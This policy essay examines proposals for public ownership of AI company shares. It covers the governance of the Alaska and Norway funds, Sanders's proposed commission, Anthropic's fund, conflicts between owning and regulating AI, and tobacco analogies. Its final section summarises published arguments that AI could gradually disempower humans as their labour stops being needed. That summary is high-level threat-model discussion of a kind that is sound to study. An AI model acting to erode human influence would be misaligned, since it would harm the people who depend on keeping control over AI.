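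A government could avoid this problem by applying the ban only to the citizens' stake in each company. Other investors could still buy and sell ordinary shares, and the company could issue more when it needed money. Citizens would keep a lasting income, and nobody could buy their votes one at a time. But each new issue would dilute their stake unless they also received new shares, as Sanders's bill would require.

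## Who would administer a public fund, and to whom would they answer?

If citizens can't sell their stake, the people who run the fund make most of the decisions an owner normally makes. They choose which shares to buy and sell, and how to vote them. Someone must also decide how much to pay out each year and who qualifies. Different bodies can make these decisions. In Alaska, a board of trustees invests the state's oil money, the legislature sets the payout, and the revenue department checks each resident's application.

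| Administrator | Example | Who invests and votes | Who sets the payout | Who appoints the administrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury department | General Motors shares, 2009–13 | Treasury Secretary | Congress | President and Senate |
| Independent board | Alaska Permanent Fund | Six trustees and the managers they hire | Legislature, subject to the governor's veto | Governor |
| Independent commission | Sanders's fund | Seven commissioners | Congress | President and Senate, from a congressional list |
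| Fund under parliament's mandate | Norway's oil fund | Central bank | Parliament | Government |
| Company-controlled entity | Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's board, though the shares carry no vote | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's trust, founders and other shareholders |

A treasury department is the simplest choice because it already exists and its head answers to an elected president. The US Treasury took about 61 per cent of General Motors when it rescued the carmaker in 2009, and sold its last shares in December 2013, having recovered over $10 billion less than it spent. It had promised to stay out of daily management and to vote only on major questions, such as the election of directors. The Obama administration chose this restraint, and another administration could have dropped it. If the Treasury held AI shares, the way it voted them might change after every presidential election.

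Congress has been more cautious with the retirement savings of federal employees. Their Thrift Savings Plan holds around $1 trillion, and the law forbids the board that runs it from voting the shares. Private fund managers vote them instead, which keeps politicians from using the votes to influence companies but gives savers no say either.

### The Alaska Permanent Fund

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The state may only invest the principal, but the legislature can spend the earnings. The fund now holds over $89 billion, according to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The governor appoints all six trustees, two from the cabinet and four from outside government. Alaskans don't elect the trustees or vote on how the fund votes its shares.

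The independence of the Alaska Permanent Fund's trustees came into question in December 2021, when they voted five to one to dismiss the fund's chief executive, Angela Rodell. Rodell had warned against withdrawing more than the fund's rules allowed, while Governor Mike Dunleavy wanted bigger dividends. She called her dismissal political retribution. Investigators working for the legislature found no evidence that Dunleavy had ordered it, but the governor appoints every trustee and may be able to influence their decisions without giving orders.

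Every resident who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intends to stay can apply for the yearly dividend, including children. A law from the 1980s sets the amount:

dividend = ½ × 21% × (the fund's net income over five years) ÷ number of eligible people

If the fund earned $4 billion in each of the five years and 640,000 people qualified, each person would get about $3,300. Adding up five years of income stops one bad year in the stock market from wiping out the payment.

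In 2016 Governor Bill Walker faced a budget deficit of more than $3 billion after oil prices collapsed. He vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic state senator, and two former Republican legislators sued. They argued that the formula was law, so the state had to pay the full amount and the governor had nothing to veto.

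The Alaska Supreme Court unanimously ruled in *Wielechowski v. State* in August 2017 that the legislature must approve the money for Permanent Fund dividends every year, whatever the dividend formula says, and that the governor can veto it. Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to commit its revenue to one purpose in advance, so that each legislature can decide for itself what to spend. A 1976 amendment made an exception for the royalties going into the fund, but the court ruled that this exception didn't cover the earnings coming out of it.

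Legislators have since largely ignored the formula. A 2018 law limits how much the state can take from the fund each year, now 5 per cent of the fund's average value over five years, and legislators must divide that money between the dividend, schools and other state spending. Dunleavy won the governorship that year after promising full dividends and back payments, but the legislature refused to pay them. The dividend was $992 in 2020 and $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high. In 2025 it was $1,000, although the formula would have given people more than $3,500.

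Alaskans therefore own their fund only in a weak sense. They can't sell their part of it, and a court won't order the state to pay them the amount set by the formula. They have some protection as voters. The state has paid a dividend every year since 1982, and a politician who tried to abolish it would probably lose the next election. But voters' anger seems to protect the dividend from abolition much better than from cuts.

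A federal AI dividend would probably be just as insecure. The US Supreme Court held in 1960 that people who have paid Social Security taxes have no property right to their future benefits, so Congress can change them. People would have a stronger claim if the law put shares in their own names.

### Norway's oil fund

Norway's fund is worth around $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, but it pays no individual dividends. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year, its expected return after inflation, which covers roughly a quarter of the national budget. People benefit through public services, so nobody has to decide who qualifies for a payment.

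Norway's parliament passes the law that governs the country's sovereign wealth fund and debates the fund's strategy every year. The Ministry of Finance writes the detailed mandate, which includes an index of shares and bonds for the fund to follow fairly closely. Norges Bank, the central bank, invests the money and votes the shares. It may not hold more than 10 per cent of the votes in any listed company. A supervisory council, elected by parliament, oversees the bank.

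Parliamentary oversight can change how a public fund is run. In 2020 Norway's central bank chose Nicolai Tangen, a hedge fund manager, to run the country's sovereign wealth fund, and let him keep a large stake in his old firm. The bank's supervisory council objected, parliament backed the council, and Tangen gave up the stake before he started. Norwegians forced this change through their representatives, which none of them could have done individually.

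The fund's votes have had less effect. It owned a little over 1 per cent of Tesla when it voted against pay packages for Elon Musk worth about $56 billion in June 2024 and up to $1 trillion in November 2025. Shareholders approved both, the second with more than 75 per cent of the vote. The fund also supported the AFL-CIO's unsuccessful resolution on AI at Apple in 2024. At Microsoft's meeting in December 2025, it voted unsuccessfully against Satya Nadella's re-election as chair and for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems.

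The Norwegian fund's vote at Tesla in 2024 annoyed Musk, who turned down a dinner invitation from Tangen and told him by text message to make amends before asking for favours. But the fund was a small shareholder, and Musk did not have to change his plans. The fund reports its opinions well but is fairly bad at getting companies to act on them, partly because the 10 per cent limit on its holdings is meant to stop it from controlling companies.

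The fund can also refuse to own a company. An independent Council on Ethics has traditionally recommended which companies to exclude, such as those that contribute to serious human rights abuses in war, and the central bank has decided whether to follow its advice. In August 2025 the bank excluded the American machinery maker Caterpillar because Israeli forces were using its bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property. The US State Department said it was very troubled by the decision.

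In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while a committee reviewed the guidelines, but existing exclusions stayed in force. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, worried that the old guidelines might force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of the services they provide to Israel. These companies make up so much of the world's stock market that a fund without them would no longer be a broad index fund.

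Stoltenberg had a reasonable point about the fund's returns, but if a company can become too big to exclude, the ethical rules will mostly bind smaller companies. The episode also shows that parliament can quickly change the fund's purpose. It needed only an ordinary majority, and Norwegians who disagreed had no separate stake to withdraw.

### The commission in Sanders's bill

Sanders wants a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, with far more voting power than Norway's administrator has. It would vote the public's 50% stake in every large AI company and name directors to each company's board. The commission would have a chair, a vice chair, seats for AI safety, privacy and labour, and one expert each in fund management and public safety.

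The commissioners would have to promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These will often conflict. If a company wanted to release a safe, profitable customer service model that would replace 100,000 workers, a commissioner could cite worker welfare to oppose the release or financial solvency to support it. Congress would struggle to show that either vote broke the mandate. Norway's central bank has one main aim, the highest return it can get at an acceptable risk, which makes its performance much easier to judge.

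The commission would have less freedom over money. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that the bill forbids the fund from selling its shares. The yearly payout would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit yet. If the companies paid dividends worth 0.5 per cent of their value, a $7 trillion fund would collect $35 billion, or about $100 per resident, compared with $1,023 from a full 5 per cent payout.

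A big advantage of the ban on sales is that no commissioner could sell the public's votes to a friendly investor. But the commission couldn't get out of a failing company or spread the money across other industries. It also couldn't sell its shares in a company whose conduct it objected to, as the Norwegian fund did with Caterpillar.

The bill also only authorises the annual 5 per cent appropriation. Congress would still have to pass it each year, and could spend the money on housing or education instead of sending it to people. Americans would therefore be in about the same position as Alaskans after 2017.

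Sanders told reporters that the commission's decisions would be "accountable to the public". Citizens would have indirect influence by electing the president and Congress, who would pick the commissioners. Shareholders couldn't sue the fund's directors for putting the commission's goals first, and American Action Forum reports that the bill would give the same protection to other directors who agree with them.

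### Could a president dismiss the commissioners?

The answer is probably yes, because of a Supreme Court decision issued eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill. In March 2025 Trump had fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Federal law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He didn't accuse them of any of these, but told them keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

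One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. The court also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from removal at will.

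The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The summary of Sanders's bill mentions no protection against dismissal, and Congress might not be able to add one.

The commission's lawyers could argue that it differs from the FTC, which writes binding rules, judges cases and takes companies to court. The AI commission would mostly vote shares and choose directors, as a private shareholder does, while the Treasury Secretary would write the tax rules. The justices accepted that some federal offices may carry no executive power but declined to define where that power ends.

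On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court let Congress protect the Federal Reserve's governors from dismissal because of the Fed's distinct history, which the court linked to the First and Second Banks of the United States. The government owned a fifth of the shares in each bank. A creative lawyer might also argue from this history that there is an old tradition of public stakes in companies that presidents don't fully control.

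These arguments look fairly weak. The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the Fed exception as narrow and based on the independent regulation of monetary policy, and an AI fund wouldn't regulate monetary policy. The justices also wrote that an agency uses executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties". A commission that blocks a company's plans to protect workers or public safety seems to fit that description, even if it does so by voting shares.

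The majority would reply that letting the president dismiss officials makes them more accountable, because voters can punish a president who keeps bad ones. This is partly right, since everyone knows who the president is and few Americans would know the commissioners' names. But a presidential election covers hundreds of issues, and the winner would gain a great deal of influence over the whole AI industry for four years.

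The bill's limit of four members per party wouldn't prevent this. A president could dismiss the three commissioners from outside their party and leave the seats empty, since the limit doesn't require anyone to fill them. The FTC also had a party limit, but it had only Republicans after Trump fired its two Democrats.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present (a quorum) or more than a simple majority for decisions. If the AI commission needed five votes to act, four members from the president's party would need the support of at least one other commissioner. But if the president dismissed the other three commissioners, the remaining four could not act.

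A paralysed commission would suit some founders very well. If Anthropic paid Sanders's levy in every class of shares, the founders' share would keep 25.05 per cent of the general vote and the other shareholders 24.95 per cent. If the fund didn't vote its half, the founders would have:

25.05 ÷ (25.05 + 24.95) = 50.1%

This is the same majority they have today. A president who wanted to help them would only need to fire three people. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the fund to follow its last published voting policy whenever the commission lacks a quorum. An old policy would cover routine votes reasonably well, but might offer little guidance on a new kind of AI system.

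### Anthropic's board

Anthropic's own directors are in charge of its Public Benefit Fund, so no president could fire them. They stay in charge until they approve a governance structure, according to the filing that Token Runner quotes. In October, Anthropic promised to publish more about that structure in the coming months, along with a public benefit report, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). By early December it had not announced a structure.

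Citizens have no part in choosing Anthropic's directors or the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who elect most of the directors. Even workers who received money from the fund could not vote against the people who decided to end the payments. According to Zinner, the trustees must notify a committee of Anthropic's board before choosing a new trustee.

Under company control, the directors can approve a payment without waiting for Congress, and can try something unusual if AI causes a sudden wave of job losses. Anthropic wants this flexibility, which would be valuable in an emergency.

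But the directors also run the company, so their interests could conflict with the fund's. Suppose they want to sell $10 billion of the fund's shares to help people who have lost their jobs. The sale might push down Anthropic's share price when the company needs to raise money for chips, so they might decide to wait. They could also favour recipients whose gratitude would be useful to the company, such as workers in a state that is about to pass an AI law. Anthropic's promise not to use the shares for lobbying or political giving wouldn't clearly rule this out.

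Outsiders may find such choices hard to check. According to EconoTimes, accounting professor Brian Mittendorf thinks payments outside conventional charity could make the fund's public benefit harder to assess. Anthropic could address much of this problem by giving the fund its own board, with a majority of outsiders and the power to sell shares without the company's permission. Anthropic would then lose some flexibility and some control over when large blocks of its stock reach the market.

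### Safeguards and their costs

A fixed payout rule takes the yearly decision away from politicians. Most such rules pay a percentage of the fund's average value over several years, so that payments don't jump around with share prices. Suppose an AI fund pays 5 per cent of its five-year average and has been worth $7 trillion for years. If its value then halves and stays there, the average at first falls only to $6.3 trillion:

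(4 × $7 trillion + $3.5 trillion) ÷ 5 = $6.3 trillion

Each resident's payment falls from $1,023 to $921 in the first year and reaches $512 only in the fifth, which gives people time to adjust. But that first payout takes 9 per cent of the fund's reduced value, so under this rule the fund spends its money fastest just after a crash. A fund that isn't allowed to sell shares could follow such a rule only if the companies paid large enough dividends.

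The Alaskan court case also shows that a rule in an ordinary law may not bind anyone. A constitutional guarantee would be much stronger. The principal of Alaska's fund has had one since 1976, and that guarantee has survived budget crises that cut the dividend. But a constitutional guarantee also makes a mistake very hard to correct. If Alaska's constitution had guaranteed the full dividend in 2025, the state would have had to find more than $2 billion for it, well above what it spends on schools. A federal amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The last one was ratified in 1992, so an AI fund should not be designed to depend on one.

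Electing the fund's trustees would let citizens remove them without waiting for a presidential election. CalPERS, which manages the pensions of California's public employees, lets its members elect six of its 13 board members. In 2018 Jason Perez, a police officer who thought the fund gave too much weight to social causes and too little to returns, defeated the board's president. Members can change their fund's direction this way, but they can also replace an experienced trustee with a less experienced one, and unions or companies can spend heavily on their preferred candidates.

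Electing trustees is harder under the US Constitution, which requires federal officers to be appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department. The public therefore couldn't elect the heads of a federal commission, but Congress could put the shares in a trust outside the government. It created such a trust in 2001 to invest railway workers' pension money. Railway unions choose three of its trustees, railway companies choose three, and those six choose the seventh. The president can't dismiss any of them.

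An AI trust could work in a similar way, with citizens electing most of the trustees. But courts look at who really controls such a body, so the government couldn't appoint a majority and still call the trust private. Congress might also hesitate to give half of the AI industry to trustees that neither it nor the president could remove. The law would need to let citizens recall trustees and sue any who misused the money.

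Publishing the fund's votes takes far fewer resources. Norway's fund announces its votes five days before each company's meeting, usually with a short explanation when it opposes the board. Citizens can then see whether the fund follows its own principles, and other investors can copy its votes. But powerful people also learn whom to blame. Before the votes count, a company could threaten to move a data centre, or a president could threaten a trustee's job. A fund could reduce this pressure by announcing its general policy in advance and its individual votes only after the meeting, though other investors could then no longer follow its lead.

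Several competing funds would make it harder for one group to capture all of the public's shareholder votes. If five funds each held 10 per cent of a company, someone who took over one of them would control 10 per cent instead of 50. The public could also compare the funds' results. Sweden tried this in 2001, when it divided its pension reserves equally among four funds with the same investment rules. It later decided that the duplication cost too much, and parliament voted in 2025 to merge some of the country's pension funds.

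Competition between funds wouldn't help much if the same president appointed every board. Citizens could choose which fund holds their stake, and move it if they disliked how the fund voted. But most people would probably stay with their first fund, and the rest might pick the one with the best advertisements, as many Czechs did when they gave their vouchers to Viktor Kožený. The government could ban advertising and limit each fund's size, but it would then need a regulator to enforce those rules and a way to stop politicians from controlling the regulator.

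## Would a government that owns AI shares regulate AI less strictly?

A government with shares in AI companies would have to enforce rules that can lower the value of those shares. It would probably become somewhat more lenient, although the evidence from other industries is mixed. Some critics worry instead that politicians would use the shares to control AI companies for their own ends. A government could do both, by protecting its companies from competitors and lawsuits and expecting political favours in return.

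### How payouts could weaken regulation

Suppose a public fund holds $7 trillion of AI stock and pays out 5 per cent of its value each year, or $1,023 per resident. A safety regulator then delays several new models, and AI share prices fall by 10 per cent. The fund loses $700 billion, and each person's payment drops by about $102. Everyone can see the smaller payment, but few people will notice a harm that the delay prevented. A politician who wants to be re-elected therefore has a reason to pressure the regulator.

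The $102 is a real cost to the public, so officials should give it some weight, but they could make bad decisions if they count only the fund's income. For example, a merger between two AI companies might let them charge American customers $20 billion more a year. A fund with half the shares would gain $10 billion. The average resident would pay $58 more and get back $29, so the government should block the merger. But an official who has to balance the budget may consider only the $10 billion. Roemer's argument that equal owners would want companies to avoid harm assumes that somebody weighs the harm against the income.

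In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier object that the managers of a public fund would support Nvidia's chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang warns in The Wire China that a government with a stake in an AI lab might hesitate to intervene over safety, competition or content. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) adds that the government would have an incentive to keep the companies from failing, at taxpayers' expense.

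The government already has a financial interest in these companies, though, because it taxes their profits at 21 per cent, or $21 of every $100 of taxable profit. With 5 per cent of the shares, it would also have a claim on about $4 of the remaining $79, for a total of about $25. With half the shares, the total would be about $60. OpenAI's offer would therefore hardly change the government's incentives, while Sanders's levy would change them a lot.

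### Buying insurance

OpenAI's offer might still win some goodwill, which would fit Zuckerman's suggestion that AI companies want insurance against regulation. At OpenAI's March valuation, 5 per cent of its stock was worth $42.6 billion. If a strict new law would cut the company's value by a fifth, or about $170 billion, the gift would pay for itself if it made that law about 25 percentage points less likely. A president who had told voters that AI shares would make them rich might well hesitate to sign such a law.

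An LPE Project essay that supports a compulsory tax paid in shares calls voluntary deals "another form of corruption" because companies could use them to bribe Trump to stall regulation. That description seems too strong for a gift with no conditions, but the public would have trouble finding out whether a gift had conditions. A company has less to bargain with if the law takes its shares anyway. But after a compulsory levy, the government would still own the shares and want them to gain value.

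If only OpenAI handed over stock, the government would also have a reason to favour it over Anthropic and Google. OpenAI executives reportedly suggested that other leading developers contribute similar stakes, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. That would reduce favouritism among the big companies, but new competitors without a government shareholder might still be at a disadvantage. American Action Forum worries that companies could use the government's directors to argue for rules that keep newcomers out. Regulation could then get stricter for start-ups and looser for companies in which the public owns shares.

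### Political control

The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* (2026) predicts that AI companies with a dominant government shareholder would try to placate politicians instead of improving their technology. It also warns that officials would use the stake to spy on Americans or control what they read, citing the pressure officials put on technology companies over "disinformation" during the pandemic. The American Action Forum thinks the problem would spread to suppliers, who might win contracts with AI companies through their connections to the White House.

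Some people on the left agree. The economist Dean Baker objects to Sanders's fund because Trump already uses the government to enrich his family and make businesses suppress criticism. CEPR, Baker's think tank, points out that Trump can already threaten companies with regulation or withhold military contracts.

That argument partly suggests that shares would matter less, since a president can evidently pressure companies without owning shares in them. But a company can fight a regulation in court or do without a government contract. It has much less protection against its own directors, who can replace the chief executive and order changes to a model's rules. If the president can dismiss the people who vote the public's shares, as now seems likely for Sanders's commission, the president may in practice control those directors.

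### The case for public votes

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presents the public's votes as a way to slow AI down. Directors are in some ways better placed to do this than regulators, because they can ask about a dangerous product while engineers are still building it. Regulators often learn of one only when it is ready for release.

*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026), an article in The Nation, defends public stakes more for democratic reasons than financial ones. Voters don't elect OpenAI's board, and can't decide whether a chatbot should put keeping people engaged above telling them the truth. Wilkins and Tucker, both of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, want public shareholders to bring citizens' views into such decisions. For example, a public director might oppose misleading AI content or a plan to power a data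 centre with gas.

*Private Profits and Public Business*, a law review article, argues that regulation may also not be enough because a government can't foresee every situation when it writes a rule, especially in an industry where innovation matters. This is probably the best argument for giving the public votes in AI companies, because a board can respond to a new AI ability within days, while Congress may take years.

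Wilkins and Tucker also cite Norway, which told its fund to press the companies it invests in to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, even though the fund's money came from oil and gas. This is decent evidence that a government can want more from its shares than profit, but weaker evidence that companies will comply, since the fund often loses shareholder votes.

Wilkins and Tucker admit that the government might misuse public stakes. A cautious administration might never oppose a company's managers, and a corrupt one might use its directors to enrich the president's family. They propose that Congress oversee the government's shareholder votes as it oversees regulation. But Congress would also decide how to spend the dividends, so it would have the same conflict of interest as the Treasury.

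This conflict might be mild at first. Wilkins and Tucker expect dividends of only tens of billions of dollars a year at current valuations. If the fund received $35 billion, that would be about half a per cent of the federal budget, and Congress could afford to lose some of it. The conflict would grow if the plan succeeded. If the fund ever paid everyone $15,650 a year, a 10 per cent cut would cost each person $1,565, and people with no other income would fight hard to prevent it.

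Sanders doesn't rely on votes alone. In September he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and again called for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Both measures would probably make his proposed fund less valuable, but they are easier to support now than they would be after the fund had started sending people money.

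### Public power plants and water utilities

Some of the best evidence on how governments regulate their own property comes from American environmental law. Konisky and Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) compares public and private facilities that do the same work under the same rules. It uses records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Public bodies, mostly local governments, owned 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the water utilities.

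Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for differences such as a facility's size, past violations and county poverty rate. The table gives their estimates for public facilities compared with similar private ones.

| Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a clean-air rule | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Commits a high-priority clean-air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
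| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring and reporting violations by water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Punished for a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fined for a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action against a water utility after a violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. About 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals were breaking a clean-air rule in a typical year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that reports to federal regulators, public ones still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The evidence of lenient enforcement is weaker than the evidence of rule-breaking, because only the result for fines is significant.

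Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics rather than profit. The manager of a city water utility may need elected officials to approve higher bills before buying better equipment, while a private company can often pass the cost on more easily. Public managers also have allies who can help them avoid complying with the law. After a court stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, from finishing a dam that threatened an endangered fish, Congress exempted the dam from the law.

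Unlike a city water utility, a half-public AI company would still have private investors and aim to make a profit, so the results on rule-breaking may be a poor guide. The reluctance to fine public bodies seems more relevant, because a regulator that fines a city takes money from the people it is supposed to protect. If the government fined a half-public AI company $1 billion, the public would in effect pay half of the fine to itself. Private shareholders would still lose $500 million, so the fine would still deter the company somewhat.

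### Tobacco money

American states depend on tobacco money, even though they own no shares in cigarette companies. In 1998, 46 states settled lawsuits against the four biggest manufacturers in return for yearly payments that continue indefinitely and shrink when people buy fewer cigarettes.

In 2003, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond. Philip Morris warned that it might miss a $2.5 billion payment to the states as a result, and the attorneys general of 37 states asked the judge to reduce the bond (Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*). The judge cut the bond to a $6 billion note plus about $800 million in deposits. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids accused the company of trying to "bully and blackmail" the states. The Illinois Supreme Court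 threw out the verdict in 2005.

Public officials who had sued a company for harming people later helped it in a similar case because they needed its money. An AI dividend could easily put officials in the same position if a court ordered a company to pay billions to the victims of a dangerous model.

But the states kept regulating tobacco. Governing reported that 21 of them had raised tobacco taxes in the year before the Illinois case, and many later banned smoking in bars and restaurants. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 24 per cent in 1998 to about 11 per cent in 2023. California had the most to lose from a missed payment, about $331 million, but it did not join the request to the judge (California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*).

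Governments that own tobacco companies have behaved very differently from one another. State-owned companies make more than 40 per cent of the world's tobacco products, according to *State-ownership of tobacco industry* (Hogg, Hill and Collin, 2016). Thailand's finance ministry owns one of them, which has a monopoly on making cigarettes in the country. Yet Thailand banned cigarette advertising in 1992, and in 2019 it became the first country in Asia to require plain packaging. Its health ministry, which doesn't depend on the company's profits, is in charge of tobacco control.

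The advertising ban may also have helped the state company, because it stopped foreign brands that had just entered the market from advertising to win customers. A government that owned part of OpenAI might similarly support strict safety rules that OpenAI could meet and smaller rivals couldn't.

Japan's case is closer to the AI proposals, because its government is the largest shareholder in a listed company, Japan Tobacco. The finance ministry holds the shares and oversees the tobacco industry. Japanese cigarette packs carry written warnings but no pictures of diseased lungs. Murphy and Crossley (2019) report in *Smoking cessation* that state-owned tobacco companies in Japan and China conflict with the commitments their governments made in an international tobacco treaty.

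Private ownership doesn't guarantee better rules either. The Examination reports that cigarette consumption boomed in several former Soviet countries after they privatised their state monopolies without passing effective tobacco laws. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, a comparison of 30 countries, found that industry interference in health policy was not significantly greater where the state owned a tobacco company. But few of those countries had a state-owned tobacco company, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

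### Possible remedies

The table compares some ways to reduce the conflict between owning AI companies and regulating them.

| Arrangement | Public income depends on AI profits | Officials can direct companies as shareholders | Public has shareholder votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting AI shares | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-voting AI shares | Yes | No | No |
| Broad index fund | Partly | Very little | Yes, but few per company |
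| Voting AI shares and a separate regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tax on AI profits | Yes | No | No |

Non-voting shares would stop politicians from electing a company's directors, but the government would have just as much reason to go easy on the companies. A $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion if AI shares fell 10 per cent, with or without votes. The public would also lose the votes that Sanders wants to use to slow the companies down. Non-voting shares are therefore worse than voting ones for someone who mainly fears weak regulation, though they could still be worthwhile for someone who fears the president more than the companies.

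A broad index fund does more to reduce the financial incentive to regulate AI leniently. If AI companies made up a third of a $7 trillion fund, a 10 per cent fall in their shares would cut each person's payment by about $34, compared with $102 if the fund held only AI shares. The index fund would also lose money when AI hurt other businesses. Suppose a new model would raise the value of AI companies by 3 per cent but help criminals attack banks and shops, lowering the value of all other companies by 2 per cent. A fund that held only AI shares would gain 3 per cent. The index fund would lose about a third of a per cent, which would give the government a financial reason to delay the model.

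However, index funds already invest heavily in AI. Zuckerman notes that seven big technology companies make up roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from just over a fifth in 2022. A fund that invested worldwide would depend less on these companies. Share prices also don't reflect harms that cost companies nothing, such as a chatbot making its users lonelier.

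Separating the owner from the regulator has worked reasonably well for Thailand. The United States also separated the two roles in offshore oil. Until 2010 one agency, the Minerals Management Service, both collected the government's royalties and enforced safety rules on the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers that year, the Obama administration split the agency so that safety inspectors no longer worked for the people who raised the revenue. Congress could likewise keep AI safety officials out of the Treasury and forbid the fund's managers to contact them about particular cases. But the president would appoint the heads of both bodies, and might want the payments to keep rising.

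Tech Policy Press proposes a rule that no public stake may exempt a company from competition law, liability or safety regulation, or give it an advantage in winning government contracts. This would prevent explicit deals, but it would do less to stop a regulator from quietly deciding not to investigate. Letting injured people sue the companies directly would help with that.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather use taxes to share the money and other methods to influence the companies. A tax on profits wouldn't give the government a role in running the companies, but if it raised as much as the shares, the government would depend just as heavily on AI profits. The tobacco settlement created a conflict of interest even though it involved no shares. People might defend the money less fiercely if it went into the general budget than if they received it as an AI dividend.

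Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use would create a different incentive from owning shares. The government would gain nothing from a merger that raised prices, because customers would probably use less AI, so data centres would use less electricity. But it would still lose revenue whenever it limited the construction of data centres.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier want governments to influence how companies behave by developing public AI models that private ones would have to match or beat. Their example is Apertus, which Swiss public institutions built with properly licensed data on public supercomputers. They concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it gives those companies little reason to change. If a public model did compete seriously, the government would have a new conflict of interest, because it would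 be regulating its own model's rivals.

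## Would ownership protect people once their labour is no longer needed?

Shares in AI companies would probably protect people well in a country whose courts and elections still worked, but such a country could also support them through ordinary taxes. The harder case is a government that no longer needs its citizens for much. Several writers on AI expect such governments to neglect people, who might then lose their stakes just when they had nothing else to live on. The argument goes like this:

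1. A share is only a legal claim.
2. Such claims hold because courts and police enforce them, and governments pay and equip the courts and police.
3. Governments have respected ordinary people's claims partly because they needed those people to work, pay taxes and fight.
4. AGI and robots may take over this work, including that of soldiers, police officers and civil servants.
5. A government could then cut or cancel people's claims at little cost to itself, when they no longer had wages to fall back on.

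Some history supports the idea that governments listen to people they need. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. Taxes on personal income and payrolls still provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so a government that let its workers become poor would soon run short of money. But governments also support many people who can't work or fight. Anyone who argues that people will lose protection once their labour is no longer needed therefore has to show that sympathy, habit and elections alone would not protect them, which is much harder to establish.

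### How people could lose their leverage

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. A government that relies on oil revenue gains little from good schools, because they don't increase oil production. Drago and Laine expect governments that rely on taxes from AI companies to have equally little reason to invest in people. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

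By this measure, a generous AI dividend would itself make the United States rather like an oil state. Paying everyone a poverty-line income would take $5.4 trillion a year, slightly more than the federal government now collects in taxes. Americans would be much better off than most people in oil states, but their government would be supporting them rather than being supported by their taxes.

Payouts are only part of Drago and Laine's remedy. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests that governments prepare a sovereign wealth fund with stakes in highly automated companies, which would have to pay a set percentage directly to citizens. Governments could also write a duty to meet everyone's basic needs into their constitutions. But Drago and Laine doubt that laws and institutions will hold for long if the people running them have no reason to care about citizens. They would rather develop AI that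 makes workers more useful, so that people have more time to acquire wealth and parts of the AI economy. They also hope every home will eventually have an AI chip, and they want to ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of control that nobody has to plan. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today because they depend on human work and judgement. Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI, and each loss of influence makes the next harder to resist. For example, a company can spend its AI profits lobbying against rules that would protect workers. People might live comfortably on dividends or a basic income for much of this time while having less and less say over what the economy produces.

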